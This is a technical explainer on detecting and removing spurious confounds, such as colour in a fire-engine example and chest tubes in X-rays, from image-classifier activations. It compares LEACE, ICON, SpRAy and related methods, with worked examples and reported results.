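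Unit C from the fire-engine example responds only to red fire engines. On balanced images, its correlation is 0.50 with colour and 0.50 with the object. A filter that drops units whose correlation with colour is above 0.25 therefore removes C, along with its information about the object. If the correlation is computed only on images without a fire engine, it is zero, and the filter keeps C even though red raises its activation by 2 among fire engines.

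LEACE changes C without solving the problem. Suppose the layer consists of C and a unit that gives the colour exactly. On balanced images, LEACE makes the colour unit constant and changes C's group means as follows:

| Unit C | Red fire engine | Other fire engine | Red, no fire engine | Neither | Colour effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After LEACE | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

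The colour effect is now zero only because red raises C by 1 among fire engines and lowers it by 1 among other subjects, which cancels out. Anyone who knows whether the image shows a fire engine can still read its colour from C. A classifier that answers "fire engine" whenever C is above 1 would still recognise only red fire engines.

In general, LEACE fitted to balanced images sets every unit's colour effect to zero but can leave the interactions in place. In an extreme case described by He and colleagues, the object and the confound are independent and each is present in half of the images. If an activation is 1 only when exactly one of them is present, the confound can't be predicted from the activation alone, but it can be predicted perfectly from the activation and the label together.

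Removing the difference between red and non-red images separately within each class would eliminate the interaction. In this two-unit layer, however, it would make both units constant and so also remove C's information about the object, because all of C's response to fire engines also depends on colour.

### Removing the object along with the colour

When half of the images show fire engines, and 95% of these and 5% of the rest are red, object and colour have a correlation of 0.9. A perfect object unit, with an activation of 1 for every fire engine and 0 for everything else, has the same correlation with colour, so the filter deletes it, even though changing a vehicle's colour would never change the unit's activation. The vehicle unit A has a correlation of 0.83 with colour on these images but only 0.09 on balanced ones. Computing correlations on balanced images, or within one class, keeps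 both units.

LEACE doesn't delete the object unit, but it can make it depend on colour. Suppose a layer contains a perfect object unit and a perfect colour unit:

| Object unit | Red fire engine | Other fire engine | Red, no fire engine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After LEACE on the images as collected | 0.55 | 1.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| After LEACE on balanced images | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

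On the images as collected, the object unit averages 0.95 for red images and 0.05 for others. LEACE makes these averages equal by giving the unit a colour effect of −0.9. The two majority groups, red fire engines and images with neither property, were 1 apart and are now 0.1 apart. With a little noise, a classifier would start to confuse these groups, which it previously separated easily.

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) reports this reversal in real networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. After iterated projection, LEACE or a related method, classifiers with newly fitted last layers did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. Worst-group accuracy also fell as the correlation in the training data became stronger.

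Their own method searches for bird directions and background directions at the same time and forces them to be orthogonal. A direction counts as background only if it predicts the background better than chance and better than it predicts the bird. This method preserved more accuracy than the others on both image datasets, but like them, it did worse when the correlation was strong. It also assumes that bird and background directions are orthogonal, which fails if the object and confound share visual parts.

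#### Overall or within each class

He and colleagues prove that the conflict between removing a confound overall and removing it within each class is unavoidable. The covariance between an activation x and colour c splits into two parts:

Cov(x, c) = average covariance within the classes + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

Here q is the share of images with fire engines, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without a fire engine, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of red images in the two classes. LEACE sets the left side to zero. If the activation still separates the classes, and red is more common in one of them, the last term isn't zero. The covariance within the classes must then cancel it, so the activation must vary with colour among images of the same class. On balanced images ρ₁ equals ρ₀, so the last term is zero and doesn't need to be cancelled.

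They therefore propose a version of LEACE that removes the confound only within each class. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. These are the AUROC values for activations from an image model trained on X-rays:

| What the classifier detects | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each class |
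|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, better of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE damaged the linear diagnosis much more, but hid the tube no better among patients with the same diagnosis. As in the fire-engine example, it made the common combination harder to classify. The linear classifier had detected collapsed lungs more easily when there was a tube, but after LEACE it detected them less easily. Neither version of LEACE stopped nonlinear classifiers from finding the tube.

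The within-class version also has drawbacks. Each fitting set had only about 100 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung, which is few for estimating a direction among 768 activations. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly related, the within-class version's advantage was small and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Another method for medical images subtracts the difference of means according to each image's confound label. This adds information about the label to activations that previously didn't depend on it. When He and colleagues tried it on the X-rays, a nonlinear classifier detected tubes among patients with the same diagnosis better than without any filter, by 0.07 to 0.14 depending on the image model.

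#### Damage to a classifier that never used the confound

Overcorrection can happen even if the confound is easy to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that even when the confound's own features predict it perfectly, a classifier trained to separate the two groups by the widest possible margin can still give weight to the object's features. In the fire-engine example, this could happen if the least red images in the red group all showed fire engines and the reddest images in the other group showed none. Using the object would then push these hardest cases further apart. Iterated projection would remove the classifier's direction, which mixes redness with the object, and so damage the object features in its first round.

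Kumar and colleagues confirmed the damage on text, using a classifier trained to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another. The confound, negation words such as "nobody", did not vary in the training data, so the classifier could not learn the shortcut, and removing the confound should not have changed its accuracy. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used to remove the confound, iterated projection eventually lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance.

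Stopping earlier could make the model more sensitive to the confound. In an artificial task where the task and confound labels agreed 80% of the time, Kumar and colleagues found that by the round in which accuracy began to drop, changing the confound changed the predicted probability by about 25%, more than it had before any removal.

#### The cost of removing a subnetwork

Removing connections can also lower accuracy on images without the confound. In the pruning test described earlier, Le and colleagues removed the connections that represented patches, and accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, perhaps because those connections also helped to identify malignant lesions.

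The network's accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch could fall even if the connections had represented only patches. In the ISIC training set, 20% of the lesions without a patch are malignant but none of those with a patch are. The absence of a patch is therefore evidence of malignancy, and a network that can no longer detect patches loses that evidence.

In a companion experiment, Le and colleagues chose which connections to keep based on images in which every benign lesion had a patch and no malignant lesion did. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 18%, while the network still recognised benign lesions with one. They infer that the network has separate components for patches and for benign lesions, either of which can produce the answer "benign". But because patches distinguished the two classes in the selection images, the procedure favoured connections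 that detect patches. The result may therefore reflect the choice of images as much as the original network's organisation.

### Splitting activations into core and confound parts

Darbinyan and colleagues tried to avoid overcorrection by separating bird and background on balanced data. They trained a linear autoencoder that turns a network's activations z into three sets of numbers: a core part for the kind of bird, a confound part for the background, and a remainder. It minimises

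error in predicting the bird from the core part + error in predicting the background from the confound part + 10 ‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 × dependence between the two parts,

where ẑ is the reconstruction of z. The measure of dependence also captures nonlinear relationships. They repeated images from the smaller groups until all four groups had equal weight. Otherwise, penalising dependence would have pushed apart two properties that really do occur together in the data.

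They then fitted linear classifiers to different parts of a ResNet-50's representation:

| Features used | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 activations | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| Core part | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| Core part, 20 main axes of variation | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| Core part, 20 units that depend most on the bird's pixels | 93.5% | 81.0% |
| All activations, with a classifier trained on balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

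The core part did far better than the original activations but worse than the classifier trained on balanced backgrounds. Keeping only its 20 main axes of variation closed most of the gap. Darbinyan and colleagues had expected this to help because, if the encoder suppresses the background, most of the variation in the core part should come from the bird. The improvement suggests that the core part still contained some background information despite the penalty. Applying the same selection directly to the original activations lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%.

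The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the 82.9% figure has a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, about as large as its lead over the unselected core part. The rise from 78.7% to 81.7% is more reliable, since those figures varied by only 0.3 and 1.1 points when the training images were resampled.

Separation doesn't explain all of the improvement over the original activations either. A classifier that used all three parts together also gained about 6 points, even though the encoding was supposed to preserve everything. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder lost some information, which happened to include part of the confound.

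### Wrong confound labels

Every filter described here needs confound labels, and the effect of errors in those labels depends on their pattern. Suppose half of the images are red and 10% of all colour labels are wrong at random. Every measured correlation with colour then shrinks by a fifth. A unit with a true correlation of 0.30 measures 0.24, so it falls below the 0.25 threshold and passes the filter.

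LEACE is less sensitive to random errors in the colour labels. These errors shrink the covariance between colour and every unit by the same factor, so the direction to remove stays the same. With enough images, removing the covariance with the noisy labels also removes the covariance with true colour. In small samples, the errors make the estimated direction less precise.

Systematic labelling errors are worse. Suppose the four groups are the same size, but an annotator who expects fire engines to be red labels 20% of the non-red ones as red. The estimated colour direction then includes 11% of the object direction. In a layer with a perfect object unit and a perfect colour unit, LEACE would introduce a colour effect of −0.11 in the object unit. Adding more images with the same labelling errors wouldn't remove this effect.

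Automatic labels can easily contain such errors. Delzer and Bender ran each correction method that requires group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy clusters the heatmaps that explain a network's answers, so that a person can label whole clusters instead of single images. They report that SpRAy works poorly when features are complex or the groups are very unequal in size. If a cluster gets the wrong label, many similar images are mislabelled together, so the errors are unlikely to be random.

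### Checks after filtering

Each failure calls for a different check:

| Failure | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak units | Train a linear classifier on all remaining units to predict the confound, and test it on new images | It succeeds although no single unit does |
| Nonlinear traces | Repeat this with a nonlinear classifier, and with a linear one in later layers | Either does much better than the linear classifier in the filtered layer |
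| Units that need both object and colour | Compute all four group means, and predict the confound separately within each class | The interaction is large, or the confound is readable in one class |
| Overcorrection | Apply the filter to a classifier that never used the confound | Its accuracy falls, or starts to depend on the confound |
| Wrong labels | Check a random sample of labels by hand in every group | Errors are more common in some groups than in others |

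An AUROC of 0.5 is the right target for classifiers that predict the confound only on balanced images or within a class. In the fire-engine collection, knowing whether an image shows a fire engine is enough to predict red with an AUROC of 0.95. A filter that lowers the AUROC over the whole collection to 0.5 has probably removed or distorted information about the object.

Comparing a classifier's AUROC with that of the diagnosis alone can also miss what is left of the confound. In He and colleagues' X-rays, classifiers could still detect the tube after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Yet across all patients, classifiers without access to the diagnosis reached only 0.804, below the 0.886 obtained by predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone.

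Any filter that removes many dimensions could also do harm just by removing so many, so removing the same number at random is a useful control, as it is with muted latents. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random dimensions instead left the error at 0.69. A cruder eraser with the same linear guarantee raised it to 3.24, so using that eraser alone would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

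Information that survives a filter matters for accuracy only if the model uses it. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a score based on the classifier's answers:

|1 − accuracy on minority groups / accuracy of a clean classifier on the same groups|,

where the clean classifier comes from training data in which the confound doesn't vary. If the two accuracies are 60% and 90%, the score is 0.33. A score near zero doesn't rule out overcorrection, because a filter can leave minority groups unharmed while making the majority groups harder to classify. Reporting the accuracy of all four groups before and after filtering would reveal this.

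## What can be done with several confounds, empty groups or no labels?

Most of the methods so far deal with one known confound and need labelled images of every combination of object and confound. Real collections often have several confounds, lack some combinations or have no confound labels.

### Several correlated confounds

Suppose many of the red vehicles also have flashing lights, which are another confound. Each extra confound with two values doubles the number of groups. With two classes, three such confounds make 16 groups and nine make 1,024, all of which few image collections could fill.

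Scoring each confound separately avoids the small groups but attributes one confound's effect to another when the two are correlated. For example, 90% of the images with flashing lights might be red, compared with 10% of the images without them. If a unit responds only to red, and its activation is 2 higher on red images, its average activation will differ by (0.9 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.6 between images with and without lights, so it will look like a good detector of flashing lights.

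A regression on all the properties at once can correct this. It predicts the unit's activation as b + E·o + K₁c₁ + K₂c₂ + …, where o marks the object and each c marks one confound. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one property with the others held constant. This works even if some groups are empty, as long as the effects add up and no property can be predicted exactly from the rest. But when properties are strongly correlated, the coefficients become imprecise.

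Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, apply a related idea to whole layers. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among the listed properties, the label and an unexplained remainder:

1. List every labelled property, including the class label, for a set of images. Scale each property and each unit's activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
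2. Find the weighted sum of properties and the weighted sum of activations that have the largest covariance with each other. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. Subtract what each sum accounts for from its own table, and repeat the search on what is left. Stop when a new pair of sums explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The sums of activations are uncorrelated with one another, so the variances they account for can be added up.
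4. For each pair, regress the sum of activations on the properties, entering them one at a time from the largest squared weight to the smallest. Credit each property with the variance it explains beyond the properties already entered.
5. Add up each property's credits over all the pairs, as a share of the layer's total variance. The remainder is whatever no property explains, so all the shares sum to 100%.

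The order in step 4 matters because the data can't show which of two correlated properties accounts for the variance they share. ICON assigns all of it to the property with the larger weight, a convention Rane and colleagues chose to reduce false alarms.

The effect is easiest to see for a single number, such as a classifier's score for "fire engine". In the usual mix, where 95% of the fire engines and 5% of the other images are red, object and colour have a correlation of 0.9. These are the shares of the score's variance that each method would assign:

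| Score | Object, scored alone | Colour, scored alone | ICON, object / colour | ICON on balanced images, object / colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 100% | 81% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 0.6 × object + 0.4 × colour | 97% | 93% | 97% / 3% | 69% / 31% |
| 0.4 × object + 0.6 × colour | 93% | 97% | 3% / 97% | 31% / 69% |

ICON correctly assigns colour no share when the score depends only on the object. But in the second row it assigns colour just 3%, although changing the colour moves the score two thirds as much as changing the object. A small shift in the weights, from the second row to the third, almost reverses the result. So a low ICON share for a confound that closely follows the label is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Balanced images remove the problem because there is no shared variance to assign.

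### How ICON performed in tests

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on drawings of simple shapes, where they knew the right answer. They trained 90 small networks and defined 100 candidate properties, of which only 15 affected the drawings. Another 60 were correlated with one of those 15. They gave each method 30 of the properties and 500 images. They measured its error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means complete disagreement.

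At the next-to-last layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for partial R², the best of seven other methods. Partial R² measures how much less variance a regression explains when one property is left out. One layer earlier, the errors were 0.34 for ICON and 0.52 for the best other method. At the output, which is a single number, partial R² was slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15.

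Partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON at the next-to-last layer, while ICON's error levelled off at about 250. With 500 images, a useless property explains about 0.2% of the variance by chance, which adds up over a long list of properties. The comparison with linear probes is less exact, because a probe's score is not a share of variance.

In a second test, they inserted the dark rim of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in an ISIC training set, and trained a network on each version. They scored the lens as a share of the total for 18 items, nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. For the network trained without the lens, ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma had a correlation of 0.94 in the test images. A linear probe gave it up to 12%, and that share rose with the correlation, because a layer that represents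 melanoma also helps to predict the lens.

ICON also responded when networks had learned the shortcut. The lens's share at the output rose to 43% for the network trained with it in 90% of melanoma images. But in the images used for this test, the correlation between lens and melanoma was only 0.30. The experiments therefore show few false alarms at high correlation and good detection at low correlation, but not whether ICON would detect a learned shortcut that nearly coincides with the label. The fire-engine example suggests it could fail in that case. The expected score of zero is also an assumption, since a network can respond to an artefact that was absent from its training images.

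Rane and colleagues trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from other people using brain scans, and it reached 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a linear probe also pointed to drinking itself and several health-related properties. To check more directly, the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the first network's advantage over guessing apparently depended on sex.

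### The unexplained share

In the skin networks, the 18 listed items left at least about 80% of the variance in every hidden layer unexplained. At the output, they left about 55% unexplained for the network trained without the lens and about 42% for one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images. Expressing each item as a share of the listed total hides this, because an item with 10% of that total in a hidden layer would account for at most about 2% of the layer's variance.

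A large remainder could come from an unlisted confound or from a genuine feature. The label captures only differences between classes, so a unit that measures the irregularity of a lesion's border will vary among melanomas in ways the label can't explain.

The remainder also includes nonlinear responses to listed properties. On balanced images, unit C, which responds only to red fire engines, has a variance of 0.75. Object and colour explain 0.25 each. The remaining 0.25 comes from their interaction, which ICON counts as unexplained even though both properties are on the list. Adding the product of object and colour to the list would account for it. If the remainder stays large, looking at the images that differ most along its main directions may show what is missing, but someone still has to judge whether it is a confound.

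### Empty groups

Some combinations of properties don't occur in the data. Rane and colleagues met this problem with a network that estimates age from brain scans. Among the properties other than age, employment status ranked highest in a linear probe. They wanted to test the network on people whose employment was unrelated to their age, but they couldn't assemble the test set because the youngest age group had no retired people.

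The most extreme case is a collection in which every fire engine is red and nothing else is. Only two group means exist. For an additive unit with object effect E and colour effect K, they are

m(1,1) = b + E + K and m(0,0) = b.

The data determine b and the sum E + K, but not how much of the sum comes from each term. A unit with E = 2 and K = 0.2 gives the same means as one with E = 0.2 and K = 2, or one with E = 5 and K = −2.8. Allowing an interaction only adds another unknown.

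No other score can separate the effect of fire engines from the effect of red, because the labels for the two are identical across these images. A correlation, an AUROC, a probe or a difference of means gives the same result for both. Adding more red fire engines and more non-red images without fire engines makes the estimate of the two effects' sum more precise, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

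If only one group is empty, an additive unit's effects can be worked out from the other three. Suppose the collection contains red cars but no yellow fire engines. Additivity predicts the missing mean as m(1,0) = m(1,1) − m(0,1) + m(0,0):

| Unit | Red fire engine | Red, no fire engine | Neither | Other fire engine, predicted | Other fire engine, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
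| B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The prediction is right for A and B but wrong for C, which looks like a perfect fire-engine unit. The three groups contain no sign of the error, because the interaction appears only in the missing group.

Getting further requires information from outside the collection, and each kind adds an assumption:

- Edited pairs supply the missing images directly, for example by recolouring fire engines or, as Fel and colleagues did, placing the same birds on two backgrounds. They assume that the edit changes nothing else that matters and that the network treats edited images like real ones.
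- Images of one class in both colours, such as red and white cars, give the colour effect within that class. This is also the basis of Ahsan and colleagues' labelling of only two groups. Using the result for fire engines assumes that colour has the same effect on them, which is false for unit C.
- Masks that mark the confound's pixels show whether a unit's activation comes from that part of the picture. They assume that object and confound occupy different places, which rules out colour, and that the heatmap is accurate.

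A person can also supply the missing information by judging altered images. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, one of the correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared, an image generator changes each picture just enough to make the classifier switch its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If only the confound has changed, the new picture keeps its old label and joins the training set. For example, if the classifier called a red car a fire engine only because it was red, the new picture might show the same car in white.

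Delzer and Bender note that this method, unlike the others they compared, can work when the object and confound always occur together. It assumes that a generator trained on the confounded images can produce combinations absent from those images. In their tests, the teacher was a network trained on balanced images, a substitute for a human expert that favors the method. The tests also included a few images from every group.

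The method had the highest average accuracy over the four groups on six of nine datasets. It raised that average from 51.1% to 94.5% on drawings of squares but did not improve it on one set of tissue images. Bender is also one of the method's developers.

### Clustering heatmaps

When the minority images exist but nobody has labelled them, several methods try to find them from the network's behaviour. SpRAy, short for Spectral Relevance Analysis, is the heatmap-clustering method mentioned earlier. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and it has four steps:

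1. Compute a heatmap for each image that shows which parts of the picture, or which activations in a chosen layer, contributed to the answer.
2. Measure the similarity of two heatmaps h_i and h_j, for example as exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), and link each heatmap to its most similar neighbours.
3. Use the network of links to place each image in a space with few dimensions, so that images with many links between them lie close together.
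4. Find clusters in this space, look at some images from each, and decide which clusters reflect the confound.

SpRAy assumes that the classifier's use of the confound produces a consistent pattern in the heatmaps. For a confound such as colour, only heatmaps of a deeper layer are likely to show this pattern. The method also needs someone who can recognise the confound from a cluster of heatmaps.

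Delzer and Bender found that automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew most cluster boundaries by hand. They knew which confound to look for, but a user often would not. On some tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar at the edge instead of the colour cast they had chosen as the confound. On portraits labelled by hair colour, it often grouped pictures by background instead of gender. These clusters may point to additional confounds, but they don't provide the labels needed to correct for the chosen one.

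### Clustering images within a class

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues use activations to look for minority images. They average the activations for each class, then flag any image that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. They treat the flagged images in a class as its minority and the rest as its majority. They then average the two subgroup means with equal weight to estimate the class mean without the confound, just as a balanced contrast weights red and non-red fire engines equally.

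This works only if the confound is strong. Suppose that being a fire engine shifts the activations by a vector of length E, and being red shifts them by a perpendicular vector of length K. In the usual mix, a yellow fire engine is closer to the average of the other images only if 0.9K² > E², so colour must shift the activations at least 5% more than the object does. If only 75% of the fire engines and 25% of the other images were red, colour would have to shift them at least 41% more. If the colour shift is smaller than the mix requires, the method flags no yellow fire engines, even if the classifier relies partly on colour.

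Li and colleagues next learn a scaling and shift for each unit that pulls images towards these estimated means, and fit a new last layer with flagged and unflagged images equally represented. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.1%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. It was only 74.0% when random subgroups replaced the flagged and unflagged ones, so the distances carried useful information about the background. For recognising gender in portraits, with hair colour as the confound, accuracy rose only from 90.6% to 92.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker confounds.

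### Comparing errors with correct answers

*NeuronTune*, described earlier, uses wrong answers as a substitute for minority labels. It zeroes the neurons it marks as biased, then fits a new last layer with equal weight for each class. The method relies on errors happening mainly in images where the confound doesn't appear with its usual label. Blurred or mislabelled images also cause errors, which can lead it to mark the wrong neurons.

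The choice of images for finding biased neurons made a large difference to worst-group accuracy:

| Procedure | Waterbirds | Hair colour in portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| New last layer with equal classes, no neurons set to zero | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| Biased neurons found on training images | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Biased neurons found on held-out images | 92.2% | 83.1% |

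A network that has memorised its training images makes few errors on them, so there is little to compare. The held-out Waterbirds images also include a much larger share of birds on the wrong background than the training images do. The method needs no group labels, but it works better with a set of images in which the confound is less common.

Setting the biased activations to exactly zero also matters. In a version for portraits that used half of the held-out images for refitting, worst-group accuracy was 87.3% with these activations at zero, 71.5% with them multiplied by 0.2 and 73.0% with them unchanged. The new last layer can probably undo the 0.2 scaling by making the corresponding weights five times larger.

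### Spurious indicators for each channel

*Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) proposes two indicators for the units in the next-to-last layer. Its method, EvA, sets the weights of suspicious units to zero separately for each class, then refits the remaining weights.

If unbiased images are available, EvA compares how a unit's activations for one class are distributed in the training images and in the unbiased ones. The distance between the two distributions is the smallest average change in activation that would turn one into the other. In the fire-engine example, the share of red fire engines falls from 95% to 50%. If activations are constant within each group, the distance is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 for the vehicle unit A, and 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 for both the colour unit B and unit C. This indicator therefore detects C, which the comparison of errors misses. It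 assumes that only the confound's frequency differs between the two sets, because any other difference, such as a new camera, would also change the activations.

Without unbiased images, EvA measures how much each unit adds to the network's confidence. For one image, this is roughly the product of the class's predicted probability, the unit's weight and its activation. EvA treats the largest contributors as spurious, on the theory that networks learn simple features first and that confounds tend to be simple. For fire engines in the usual mix, the average activation is 2.19 for A (the vehicle unit), 2.10 for B (the colour unit) and 1.90 for C. With equal weights and probabilities, EvA would erase the vehicle unit first. It would erase the colour unit first only if that unit's weight were more than about 4% larger than the vehicle unit's.

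Unbiased images can supply the information missing from the training set, as an experiment with coloured digits shows. In training, every 0 was red and every 1 was green. In tests with mixed colours, EvA reached 97.3% accuracy when the aim was to recognise the digit and 98.7% when it was to recognise the colour. No procedure that used only the training images could have succeeded at both, because the images and labels were the same for both tasks. He and colleagues chose how many units to erase by measuring accuracy on unbiased images, so those images determined which feature EvA kept.

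### The middle of a unit's range

Images with middling activations can also help someone find minority groups to label. A unit with mean activations of 2 for red fire engines, 1 for yellow fire engines, 1 for red cars and 0 for everything else responds to both object and colour. The images that activate it most strongly are nearly all red fire engines, but those with activations near 1 come from the two minority groups. Labelling a few dozen of these would be enough to discover the confound. This assumes that the unit adds its responses to object and colour, and that noise doesn't blur the levels. Unit C has no middle level, so this method wouldn't work for it.

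### How substitute labels compare with true ones

Delzer and Bender compared true group labels with SpRAy's on datasets that each had 1,000 images, except for a natural set of ovarian follicles. In the "symmetric" versions, 98% of each class had its usual confound value. In the "asymmetric" versions, one class was split evenly between the confound values and 98% of the other shared a single value.

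SpRAy's labels were usable for only five of the nine datasets. They were nearly perfect for the drawn squares, where the confound was the brightness of the background. They were less accurate for portraits labelled by whether the person was smiling, where the confound was the opacity of a watermark. Each of the two minority groups in that dataset had ten images. SpRAy assigned 30 portraits of people who weren't smiling to one group, but only six belonged there. It assigned 12 smiling portraits to the other, and seven belonged there.

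The next table gives the average of the four group accuracies, first with true labels and then with labels from SpRAy. Group DRO is a training method that gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | New last layer | Group DRO | Confound direction removed | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% / 52.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% | 78.6% / 76.1% | 79.6% / 86.8% |
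| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% / 68.8% | 77.1% / 76.8% | 85.2% / 76.2% | 92.4% / 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% / 54.0% | 56.3% / 59.6% | 65.9% / 64.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% / 77.5% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 75.1% / 75.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% / 76.1% | 79.2% / 73.5% | 76.6% / 78.3% | 79.8% / 68.8% |

SpRAy's labels gave a lower result in 14 of the 20 comparisons, and the average drop was about 3 percentage points. This understates how much performance drops without labels, because the table leaves out the four datasets where SpRAy failed. SpRAy's labels did better in five comparisons, but probably not because they were better labels. On the symmetric squares, the two sets of labels were almost identical, yet results for the gradient penalty differed by 7 points.

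### Too few minority images to choose a model

Delzer and Bender attribute much of this instability to the choice of settings. Apart from the follicles, each minority group had eight training images and only two validation images. In a symmetric dataset, getting one more minority validation image right raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. A model that is right on 60% of minority images has a 13% chance of getting all four minority validation images right, so someone who tries 100 settings that produce such models should expect about 13 perfect scores on the minority groups.

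The validation score did mislead them. When they removed a confound's direction from a hair-colour classifier, the asymmetric test results were best at the sixth layer, but the validation score was best at the first. For the follicles, the model they selected scored 76.6% on the test set, while computing the direction differently, with all other settings the same, would have given 81.1%.

Errors in the labels can do more harm in validation than in training. On the smiling portraits, the gradient penalty scored 57.0% with SpRAy's labels and 68.7% with true labels. But one of the 20 models with the highest validation scores under SpRAy's labels did about as well on the test set as the model chosen with true labels, so the noisy labels were good enough to train a better model but not to identify it.

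The shortage of images affected the new last layer differently. This layer was fitted to a balanced set of images that the network had already seen. On most datasets the set had only eight images per group, and the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and refitting changed little. The follicle dataset had 93 images per group, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and refitting raised the average group accuracy by 10 points.

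Labelling more minority images for validation may therefore help more than trying more settings. If a model classifies 60% of a group's images correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 35 percentage points with two images and 7 with 50.
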